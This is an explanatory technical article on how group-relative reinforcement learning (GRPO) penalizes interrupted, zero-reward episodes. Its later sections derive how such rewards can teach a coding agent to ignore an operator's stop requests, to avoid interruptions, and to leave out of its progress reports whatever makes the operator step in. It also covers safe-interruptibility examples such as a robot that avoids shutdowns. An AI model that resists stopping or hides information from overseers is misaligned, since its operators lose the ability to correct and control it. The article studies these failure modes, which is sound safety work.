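# Group-relative advantages and the implicit penalty on interrupted, zero-reward episodes

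## How group-based training scores an interrupted episode

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt the same task several times and scoring each attempt against the others. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task in a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, rather than in a single reply. Some attempts end early because a time limit runs out, a machine fails or a person stops them, and these attempts usually earn a reward of zero. Depending on how the other attempts went, that zero either makes the model less likely to repeat what it did or has no effect.

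### Outcome rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than by imitating examples. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the end of the model's output or actions, is called an episode (or rollout). An agent's episode alternates between text the model writes, such as a command, and text its environment returns, such as the command's output. When the episode ends, a checking program assigns an outcome reward, a single number for the whole attempt. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the task was completed and 0 otherwise.

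Many agent environments give only this success-or-failure signal, according to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of how well agent training carries over to new domains. The signal also comes late. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes episodes with dozens of exchanges between model and environment before any reward, so a mistake on the third turn and a good fix on the thirtieth receive the same reward.

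A scoring scheme with only two values gives no partial credit for near misses. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, records an agent that was building a C compiler and submitted its work as final after seeing 778 of 780 visible tests pass. It scored zero. This was an evaluation, not a training run, and the agent chose to submit, so the episode wasn't interrupted. But a training program with the same rule would also give no credit for the 778 passing tests.

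### The policy gradient and the baseline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights so that the tokens of good episodes become more probable and those of bad episodes less so. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the core of the update as a product of two factors:

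$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the weights, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the model writes token a after the text s. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. Ψ is a score for how well things went. A positive Ψ moves the weights in that direction, a negative Ψ moves them the opposite way, and a Ψ of zero leaves them unchanged. The update for an episode is the sum of these terms over all the tokens the model wrote in it.

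The plain reward would be a valid choice for Ψ. With rewards of 0 and 1, every success would raise the probability of its own tokens, and zero-reward episodes would cause no update. This works on average over very many episodes, but each training step uses only a small sample, so the update varies a lot depending on which episodes are in it. Lambert notes that this noise is worse when rewards are sparse, because each sample is then 0 or 1 and the values do not cluster.

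The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline b, from the reward. The difference r − b is the advantage, and it takes the place of Ψ. This may look like tampering with the reward, but it changes nothing on average, provided that b does not depend on the token in question:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big] \;=\; b\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

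The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one whatever the weights are, so the extra pushes from the baseline cancel out. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6* of Stanford's reinforcement learning course, adds that a nearly optimal baseline b is the expected reward from that point on. At the start of a task with rewards of 0 and 1, this is the model's success rate.

If the model succeeds at a task half the time and b is set to 0.5, a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. A zero-reward episode, which had no effect under the plain reward, now causes an update that directly lowers the probability of its own tokens. Without the baseline, behavior that led to failure would still become rarer, but only indirectly, because successful behavior gains probability and the total is fixed.

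### GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before 2024, got b from a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict the reward to come. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, objected that this network is typically about as large as the policy and adds a heavy memory and computation burden. They also doubted that it could easily become accurate at every token when usually only the last token receives a reward.

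Their replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without the value model. For each task the policy produces a group of G episodes, each a sibling of the others, and the mean reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of episode i is

$$\hat{A}_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An episode's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The division scales every advantage in a mixed group by the same positive factor, so it changes their size but not their sign. Some recent systems only subtract the mean, including those described in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from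 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

The group mean includes the episode's own reward, so as a baseline it is not quite independent of what the model did in that episode. Lambert shows that this only scales the advantage by a constant factor. Multiplying r_i − mean by G/(G − 1) gives exactly the episode's reward minus the average reward of the other episodes in the group. The factor is 4/3 for a group of four and almost one for the 64 answers per mathematics question that Shao and colleagues sampled. Agents' episodes cost far more to run, and their groups tend to be smaller.

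GRPO gives the same advantage to every token an agent's model writes in an episode, across all its turns. The training code leaves the environment's replies out of the loss because the model did not write them. Jung and colleagues point out that this method can reinforce mistakes in a successful episode and penalize useful progress in a failed one. If an agent does forty turns of sound work before something cuts it short, all forty turns get the same advantage.

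*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on training agents, and DeepSeek used it to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Why an interrupted episode earns zero

An interrupted episode is one stopped before the task is complete by something outside the model's own plan. It gets zero reward, usually because the checker has no finished result to test rather than because it penalizes the stop itself.

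Software repair is the clearest example of this. The agent receives a description of a bug and must submit a patch, a set of code changes that the checker then tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the patch's score if the agent successfully submitted it, and to 0 otherwise. It also limits the agent to 300 seconds of interaction. Any failure before submission therefore earns 0, whether the agent was hopelessly lost or one command from finishing.

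*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a system in which the agent uses one tool to write its changes to a patch file and a separate command to submit them. Writing the patch doesn't submit or score the changes. Training episodes end at 60 turns or about 65,000 tokens of context, whichever the agent exceeds first. An agent that hits the limit between the two commands leaves a complete patch on disk, one command short of submitting it.

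*SWE-Master* (2026) measured how often good work goes unrewarded in this way. Early in the training of its coding agent, roughly 20% of episodes ran out of tokens or turns and earned zero. Later tests showed that about 24.3% of the unsubmitted patches resolved the issue, so about one episode in twenty produced a correct repair but earned no reward. The agent was partly responsible, since it often kept writing and rerunning tests when it could have submitted.

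Some interrupted episodes can be resumed instead of being scored zero. DeepSeek's computing cluster can suspend any running job at any time to make room for a more urgent one, so DeepSeek-V4's training system saves each token as the model generates it and later resumes from the same place. Unfinished episodes therefore don't have to go to the checker. The developers warn against the easier option of restarting episodes from scratch, because short answers are more likely than long ones to finish before a suspension, and restarts would therefore bias the model toward short answers. But when an agent crashes its own environment during the training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance by deleting system files, the episode counts as failed.

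### Forced interruptions and stop requests

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a program that misreads dates. The agent has found the faulty function and edited one of the two files that need changes, but it hasn't submitted anything yet.

A forced interruption, such as the operator shutting the machine down or the agent reaching its turn limit, ends the episode whatever the model does at that point. The model's earlier behavior may still have affected the odds of an interruption. An agent that reruns the same tests ten times will hit a turn limit more often than one that doesn't, but the chance of a power failure doesn't depend on how the agent has been working.

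Suppose instead that the operator leaves the machine running and types, "Stop here, I'll do the rest myself." This is a stop request, an interruption that reaches the model as text and takes effect only if the model complies. The checker only runs tests, so it doesn't take the message into account. If the model complies, the episode ends with the repair half done, and the checker returns 0. If the model ignores the message, edits the second file and submits a working patch, the checker returns 1.

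This account of the stop request is derived from the reward rule. In the coding runs described above, the reported zeros came from exhausted budgets and crashed machines, not from an agent that obeyed a request to stop. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes training such an agent, comes closest to discussing this case. It observes that a reward based only on success encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely, and that agents in real use must recognize when to abstain. Giving up on a hopeless repair differs from obeying a person, but this kind of reward gives no credit for a well-judged halt in either case.

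### Two groups of four

Suppose the agent attempts the date repair four times, and something interrupts episode A halfway through. The table shows two ways the other three episodes might go. Each episode's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, with no division.

| Episode | Mixed group: result | Reward | Advantage | All-zero group: result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
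| A | Interrupted | 0 | −0.5 | Interrupted | 0 | 0 |
| B | Working patch | 1 | +0.5 | Patch fails tests | 0 | 0 |
| C | Working patch | 1 | +0.5 | Patch fails tests | 0 | 0 |
| D | Patch fails tests | 0 | −0.5 | Patch fails tests | 0 | 0 |

A mixed group contains at least one success and at least one zero. Here the mean reward is 0.5, so the interrupted episode, A, gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as episode D gets for a finished patch that doesn't work. The update makes every token the model wrote in episode A less likely, including its correct diagnosis of the bug. If A ended because the agent complied with a stop request, the update also makes the tokens in which it agreed to stop less likely.

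In an all-zero group, the mean reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't push the model in any direction. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) states the general rule that a group with identical rewards contributes no gradient. Such groups occur often enough that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists the share of samples that come from them among the metrics logged during training. That share includes both groups in which every episode succeeded and groups in which every episode failed.

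## The negative advantage of a zero-reward episode when a sibling succeeds

In the mixed group of four above, the interrupted episode had an advantage of −0.5 because two of its three siblings succeeded. If all three had succeeded, the mean reward would have been 0.75 and the episode's advantage would have been −0.75. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the advantage again. When every reward is 0 or 1, the episode's advantage depends only on the size of the group and the number of successes in it.

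### Deriving the two advantages

Suppose that k of the G episodes in a group earn 1 and the other G − k earn 0, with at least one of each. The mean reward is k/G, so each success lies (G − k)/G above the mean and each zero lies k/G below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances, and the standard deviation σ is its square root:

$$\sigma^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\left[\,k\left(\frac{G-k}{G}\right)^2 + (G-k)\left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^2\right] \;=\; \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

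Dividing each distance by σ gives the two advantages:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{zero}} \;=\; -\frac{k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} \;=\; -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{success}} \;=\; +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the same weights using the model's probability of success p in place of k/G, so a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). He points out that GRPO reinforces a success more than it penalizes a failure when success is rare, and does the reverse when success is common. In his expression, the penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. In a real group, the worst case is a single zero among G − 1 successes, which gets −√(G − 1), or −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.94 in a group of 64.

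### A group of eight

| Successes among the eight | Advantage of each zero | Advantage of each success | Each zero, using the sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.94 |
| 7 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −2.47 |

The last column is there because there are two ways to compute a standard deviation. The derivation above divides the sum of squared deviations by G, while the sample standard deviation divides it by G − 1. The formulas in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* and in Shao and colleagues' paper use only "std", which could mean either. The sample version shrinks every advantage in a group of eight by about 6 percent without changing their signs or ratios. Training code often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Adding 0.00001 to the variance changes the −2.65 advantage by less than a hundredth of a percent.

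Suppose the agent attempts the date repair eight times and a power failure ends one attempt halfway through. If only one of the other seven attempts produces a working patch, the interrupted episode gets an advantage of −0.38. If all seven do, it gets −2.65, seven times as much. In both cases, the agent may have written the same tokens before the power failed.

The factor of seven arises because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. When one of the eight attempts succeeds, the seven zero-reward episodes share a total of −2.65, and when seven succeed, the single zero-reward episode receives the whole amount. For the same reason, each interrupted episode gets a smaller penalty when an interruption affects many siblings at once. If an outage ends four of the eight attempts and the other four succeed, each interrupted episode gets −1.

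The penalty also grows as the model learns the task. If one episode is interrupted and its seven siblings run to the end, the interrupted episode's expected advantage is −0.23 when each sibling has a 10 percent chance of success, −0.93 at 50 percent and −2.09 at 90 percent. A power failure late in training therefore causes a much larger update, on average, than one near the start.

Mroueh's reading of the weights makes good sense for wrong answers, since a failure on a task the model has nearly mastered probably contains an avoidable mistake. It makes less sense for an episode cut off by a power failure, but the formula uses only rewards, so the reason for a zero doesn't change the advantage. If six episodes in a group of eight succeed, one submits a broken patch and an operator stops the last, both zero-reward episodes get an advantage of −1.73.

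An interruption can also change the advantages of the siblings. If all eight attempts succeed, the group causes no update. If a power failure reduces one attempt's reward to zero, the other seven get +0.38 each, though nothing about them has changed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, used this effect on purpose. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training, and filled two of the eight places in each group with solutions they had told the model to get wrong. If the other six are correct, the formula gives each of them +0.58. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.93 to 31.53 for the smaller model and from 38.74 to 41.22 for the larger.

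The arithmetic alone doesn't explain that gain. When Yang and colleagues added three zeros to the list of rewards, with no wrong solutions behind them, the smaller model still improved on ordinary GRPO, but the larger one fell to 35.87. They conclude that a negative example must be informative to help. A half-finished repair may be a poor negative example, since it doesn't necessarily contain a mistake.

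### One value for every token

Every token in an episode gets the episode's full advantage. In the interrupted date repair with seven successful siblings, the tokens in which the model located the faulty function get −2.65, and so does the last token before the power failed.

The same problem occurs on a small scale in mathematics answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question of how many odd primes are smaller than 30. A wrong answer in the paper's data lists all the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, then leaves 29 out of the combined list and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes the correct list of primes as strongly as the mistakes that follow it.

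To see what such penalties do, the researchers applied a single GRPO update for each question, starting from the same model every time, and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. Some barely gained, and some became less likely. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. When the researchers set all negative advantages to zero, the correct answers gained far more on many questions. Yet a full training run without negative advantages averaged 39.84 over five benchmarks, slightly below the 41.14 for ordinary GRPO. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens where it most held back the correct answers gave 41.94. The negative advantages were evidently useful overall, even though some of them were applied to the wrong tokens.

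The effect can be more serious for agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions using a search engine. They counted the first search in a wrong episode as correct if it retrieved the same documents as the first search in a successful one. By step 140 of training, about 60 percent of the wrong episodes began with a correct search, but GRPO still penalized those searches. Over the same period, the probability the model gave its own first searches fell slowly, then sharply after step 120, until the model produced nonsense. All four models they trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

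Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to this loss of probability, and the results of their fix support that explanation. They added a term to the loss that resists any fall in the probability of actions from episodes with zero or positive advantages, and all four models then trained stably. Their zero rewards came from wrong answers, but interrupted episodes also contain sound actions that receive zero reward. The share of sound actions is probably larger in interrupted episodes, because a power failure can stop an agent that has made no mistake.

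Sound work in an interrupted episode doesn't always lose probability overall, because successful siblings often contain the same work. Suppose all eight attempts at the date repair open with an identical search for the faulty function. The eight advantages sum to zero, so their effects on the shared opening cancel exactly if the code weights all tokens equally and doesn't divide by episode length. The cancellation weakens as soon as the episodes diverge. Two searches with different wording can retrieve the same documents, but the update treats them as different text, and only the one in the zero-reward episode gets the negative advantage.

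Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that follow it. In their tests, this worked better than giving each answer one score. Scoring steps this way could give an interrupted agent some credit for good work before the stop, but it requires a second model that can reliably judge unfinished work.

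### What a negative update does to token probabilities

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each possible token. Let y be the token that the model wrote and π_v the probability it gave to token v. If training could adjust the logits directly, a negative advantage Â would change them in these proportions:

$$\Delta z_v \;\propto\; \begin{cases} -\,|\hat{A}|\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\[2pt] +\,|\hat{A}|\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

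The written token goes down, and every other token goes up in proportion to its existing probability. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern for a slightly different loss, which multiplies both lines by π_y, and argues that it carries over to GRPO.

Suppose the date-repair agent's probabilities for its next command are 0.70 for "edit", 0.20 for "test" and 0.10 for "search". It correctly chooses "edit", and then the power fails. With seven successful siblings and a step size of 0.1, chosen large enough to make the change visible, "edit" falls to 0.673, while "test" rises to 0.220 and "search" to 0.107. With only one successful sibling, "edit" falls only to 0.696.

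The factor (1 − π_y) shrinks the push on tokens that the model is nearly certain of. If the model had given "edit" a probability of 0.99, the push would have been a thirtieth as strong. Grammar and command syntax therefore hardly change, and most of the update falls on choices where the model was undecided.

Zhu and colleagues found that such updates alone can improve a model considerably. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems using only its incorrect answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, close to the 76.3 percent that GRPO reached using both correct and incorrect answers. Penalizing mistakes also left more of the model's alternative approaches intact. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 96.9 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 95.5 percent after GRPO and 91.2 percent after training on correct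 answers only.

A checker had marked all of those answers incorrect, so moving probability toward the alternatives tended to help. But when a power failure cuts short a sound edit, the alternatives that gain probability are likely to be worse. Over many episodes, these shifts may cancel out or accumulate, depending on whether the agent's behavior affects its chance of getting zero reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied whole training runs. At points before the end of training, they split the update into the parts from positive and negative advantages, and used the gradients to estimate whether each part made the final model's responses to a set of held-out prompts more likely. In a GRPO run that taught Gemma4-E4B to call software functions, the positive part made these responses more likely,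 while the negative part mostly made them less likely. The results were similar for two models trained with PPO.

This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result, in which training on negative updates alone improved the model. But Wang and colleagues also found that when a model trains only on negative updates, they move it steadily toward its final responses. When positive updates are present too, as in ordinary GRPO, the negative ones set no stable target. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates then keep the model exploring alternatives, though their measurements can't establish whether it finds better ones. If the same holds for interrupted episodes, which these runs didn't include, a negative advantage would push the agent away from what it was doing but not toward any particular alternative.

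### Weights set by group composition

GRPO's clipping safeguard limits how far training can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the episode. It does little to reduce the effect of the −2.65 advantage. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that clipping limits the change in probability but doesn't change the advantage. At the first update after sampling, the probabilities haven't moved yet, so the whole advantage applies. Shao and colleagues made only one update per round of sampling, so this was true of all their updates.

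*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* focuses on lucky successes. In a group of 16, a single correct answer gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 in an evenly split group, whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed. Guessing can work because about 56 percent of the problems in a standard mathematics training set have answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. A model that always answered "2" would get 2.69 percent of the set right. The formula doesn't account for the cause of a failure either, so a single zero among 15 successes gets −3.87 whether it came from a mistake or a power failure.

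Wang and colleagues replaced the GRPO advantage with a rule they call SignBalance. Every success gets +1, and every failure gets minus the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on about 7,500 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, and compared several ways of calculating the advantage with everything else held the same. (Their rewards were +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which makes no difference to GRPO's advantages when every failure gets the same reward.)

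| Advantage rule | Average of eight benchmarks | SAT-Math (multiple choice) | MATH-500 (open answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 | 65.62 | 56.60 |
| +1 for a success, −1 for a failure | 35.09 | 71.88 | 51.80 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 71.88 | 53.60 |

SignBalance did best on average and gained most on multiple-choice tests, where guessing helps. The gap was smaller for a model with 3 billion parameters, at 43.78 against 42.80. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks they reported. Every SAT-Math score in the paper is also a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test had only 64 questions and that the gap on it was four questions.

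These results are also weaker evidence about zeros than about successes. SignBalance fixes the size of a success, but the size of a failure still depends on the group, and more steeply than under GRPO. In a group of eight, a single zero among seven successes would get −7 instead of −2.65, and each of seven zeros beside one success would get −0.14 instead of −0.38, so the ratio between the two cases grows from 7 to 49. The simpler rule of +1 and −1 does make the penalty for a zero independent of its siblings. It beat GRPO by less than a point on average and lost nearly five points on MATH-500, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the positive and negative totals no longer balancing.

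## When a negative advantage teaches a model to avoid being stopped

What a model learns from negative advantages depends on their combined effect over many episodes. If power failures interrupt careful and careless work equally often, the effects cancel. They accumulate when the model's behavior makes an interruption less likely or keeps it from taking effect.

### Interruptions unrelated to the agent's behavior

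Suppose a power failure ends one attempt in ten at the date repair, always at the twentieth turn, before any attempt has finished. Nothing the model writes affects which attempts lose power. If s is the success rate of attempts that run to the end and δ is the share that lose power, the expected reward is (1 − δ)s, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\big[(1-\delta)\,s\big] \;=\; (1-\delta)\,\nabla s$$

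The gradient points in the same direction as it would without power failures but is a tenth smaller, so the same behavior is still best.

The negative advantages of the interrupted episodes contribute nothing to this average. An interrupted episode's GRPO advantage depends only on how many other episodes in its group succeed, so the model's choices in that episode can't change it. A multiplier that doesn't depend on the episode's tokens has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

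The agent that gave "edit" a probability of 0.70 shows how this works. If it writes "edit" and the power fails, the update pushes the logit of "edit" down by 0.30|Â|. If it writes "test" or "search" and the power fails, the same rule pushes "edit" up by 0.70|Â|. The first happens 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, so the average push is

$$0.70 \times (-0.30\,|\hat A|) \;+\; 0.30 \times (0.70\,|\hat A|) \;=\; 0$$

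A sound edit loses probability when the power fails after it, and gains some back when the power fails after something else.

The rest of the push is noise. In this example its typical size (root mean square) is 0.46|Â|, which is 1.21 for a lone interrupted episode among seven successes (Â = −2.65) and 0.17 for an episode with one successful sibling (Â = −0.38). Random pushes partly cancel, so a hundred of them typically move the logit only ten times as far as one, whereas a hundred pushes in the same direction move it a hundred times as far.

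Noise with an average of zero can still change a model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0. They prove that GRPO's advantages are then symmetric around zero. To a first approximation, the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over possible answers, should therefore stay the same. But they derive a smaller effect, proportional to the square of the step size, that doesn't cancel. With two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is higher. Clipping adds a further bias. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

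Accuracy can change much more. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. They gave each version 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, with rewards assigned at random regardless of whether the answers were correct. Across twelve versions from the later stage of the original training, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The version with the largest gain began at 13.5 percent, and four of its eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. For a version from early in the original training, accuracy hardly changed.

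Every reward in these runs was random, so the noise was far heavier than an occasional power failure would cause, and none of the episodes had been interrupted. The results show that an operator can't assume noise is harmless because it averages to zero. But interruptions didn't cause the drift, and training can't teach a model to avoid power failures if its behavior has no influence on them.

### A fixed chance of interruption per turn

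Real power failures don't wait for the twentieth turn. If one is equally likely at any turn, the agent's behavior in that turn still makes no difference, but a longer episode runs a greater risk overall. With a chance h of interruption per turn, an episode that needs T turns survives with probability (1 − h)^T, and the expected reward becomes

$$s\,(1-h)^{T}$$

Suppose the agent can repair the date program in two ways. A quick patch takes 20 turns and works 75 percent of the time. A more careful repair, with extra testing, takes 40 turns and works 90 percent of the time. Without interruptions, the careful repair has the higher average reward. With a 1 percent chance of interruption per turn, the average reward is 0.613 for the quick patch and 0.602 for the careful repair, so training now favors the quick patch. Training would favor the careful repair only if it worked more than 92 percent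 of the time without interruptions.

Here the model does learn to avoid being stopped, but only by finishing sooner. This may help an agent that keeps rerunning tests when it could submit. If the interruptions come from an unreliable training cluster, though, and the trained agent will run on machines that rarely fail, it will have learned to hurry unnecessarily.

The risk can also depend on the kind of work. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator considers the outdoor work more important and only wanted to keep the robot dry.

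### Stop requests

When asked to stop, a model can avoid the zero reward more directly by continuing. The analysis below is derived from the reward rule, not from observations of a training run.

Suppose that the operator asks the agent to stop in the middle of the date repair. The agent complies with probability c and earns 0. Otherwise it carries on and succeeds with probability s. The success rate is therefore q = (1 − c)s, and its gradient has two parts:

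$$\nabla q \;=\; -\,s\,\nabla c \;+\; (1-c)\,\nabla s$$

The second part is ordinary improvement at the task. The first pushes compliance down with a strength of s, the probability of success that the agent gives up by stopping. If the agent would have succeeded 80 percent of the time, each additional percentage point of compliance lowers its success rate by 0.8 percentage points. An agent with no chance of success loses nothing by stopping, so the pressure against compliance is weak early in training and grows as the agent becomes more capable.

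This push always has the same sign, unlike the push from a power failure. How fast compliance falls also depends on the current compliance rate. If a single logit controls the probability of compliance, c, the push on that logit is −s·c(1 − c). With s = 0.8, that is −0.0079 when the agent complies 99 percent of the time, −0.072 at 90 percent and −0.2 at 50 percent. If a model almost always complies, its compliance will therefore fall slowly at first, then faster.

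### How the pressure divides between episodes

The pressure on compliance reaches the weights through two kinds of episode: those in which the agent complied and those in which it carried on. The baseline b determines how much comes through each. Complying has a probability of c and an advantage of −b, and the gradient of its log probability is ∇c/c. Carrying on has a probability of 1 − c and an average advantage of s − b, and the gradient of its log probability is −∇c/(1 − c). Multiplying these out gives

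$$\underbrace{c\,(-b)\,\frac{\nabla c}{c}}_{\text{complied}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-c)(s-b)\left(-\frac{\nabla c}{1-c}\right)}_{\text{carried on}} \;=\; -\,b\,\nabla c \;-\;(s-b)\,\nabla c \;=\; -\,s\,\nabla c$$

The baseline b cancels out of the expected update, but it determines which episodes the pressure comes from. When b = 0, complying episodes cause no update, and all the pressure comes from successes by agents that ignored the request. When b = s, all of it comes from complying episodes.

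In group-based training, the baseline depends on how many siblings received the request. Suppose the agent complies 90 percent of the time, succeeds 80 percent of the time when it carries on, and makes eight attempts. If all eight receive the request, the siblings' average reward is only 0.08, because most of them stop. If just one attempt receives it, the other seven run undisturbed and average 0.8. The table gives the pressure on c for each episode that received the request, taking b to be the average reward of the other seven. (GRPO's own mean differs only by a constant factor.)

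| Who receives the request | Baseline b | Through episodes that complied | Through episodes that carried on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight attempts | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.72 | −0.80 |
| One attempt | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

When every attempt receives the request to stop, a developer who checked only the compliant episodes would find almost no penalty. The pressure to ignore the request comes from the rare attempt in the group that does so, finishes the repair and gets a large positive advantage. If compliance rises to 99 percent, about 94 percent of groups contain no success and cause no update. The pressure then comes in occasional large updates, and a short training run might not include one.

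When only one attempt in a group receives the request to stop, an agent that complies gets a negative advantage whenever any other attempt in the group succeeds. Compliance can therefore lose probability even if no episode in the batch ignored a request, and some of that probability goes to carrying on. These updates would cancel, like those from a power failure, only if the agent were certain to comply, whatever words it used.

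When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two totals are no longer equal. With the same numbers, full GRPO gives a total of −1.91 when all eight attempts receive the request and −1.69 when only one does. The division changes little about how each total is split between complying episodes and the others. In the first case, complying episodes contribute −0.19 and the others −1.72. In the second, complying episodes contribute the whole total.

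All of this assumes that the request arrives whatever the agent does. If the agent can influence the chance ρ of receiving one, the expected reward is

$$\rho\,(1-c)\,s \;+\; (1-\rho)\,s \;=\; s\,(1-\rho c)$$

The pressure on compliance is now −ρs, and a second pressure, −cs, acts on the chance of being asked to stop. The second pressure is strongest for an agent that always complies, because it loses the whole reward whenever it is asked, while an agent that ignores requests has no reason to prevent them. A coding agent might learn to omit from its progress reports whatever tends to make the operator step in.

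*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical case of this kind with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. The car behind learns to follow so closely that he is afraid to brake, even though his car would still stop if he did.

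### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong proposed a formal standard for agents that don't learn from interruptions in this way. Their interruption scheme has a rule for when to interrupt, a probability θ that the interruption takes effect, and a substitute policy that then chooses the agent's actions, such as one that makes a robot stand still. An agent is safely interruptible if, for every such rule and substitute policy, θ can rise toward 1 during training while the agent still learns the behavior that would be optimal if no one ever interrupted it again. The probability has to start below 1 because if an operator always stops the agent at the door of a room, the agent can't learn how much reward it could get inside.

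El Mhamdi and colleagues say more simply that the agent should learn how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. The warehouse robot fails this test because it would do better outdoors if the shutdowns ended.

Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, passes. It keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in situation x. After each step, it moves that estimate toward

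$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a')$$

where r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next situation and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The formula uses the best next action according to the current estimates, even if an operator forces the agent to do something else. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each situation, but they don't change the values that the estimates approach, provided that the agent continues to try everything.

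A related method called Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that actually came next, so a forced action lowers the estimated value of whatever led up to it. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two methods on a small example with two positions and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first position and earn 0.9 per step, or use the second as well and earn 1 per step, but in the second position an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Staying is worth 1.8 in total. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if the operator intervenes at least half the time. Q-learning learns to move anyway, while Sarsa learns to stay in the first position, where no one interrupts it. Changing Sarsa's update slightly, so that it uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one, makes it safely interruptible too.

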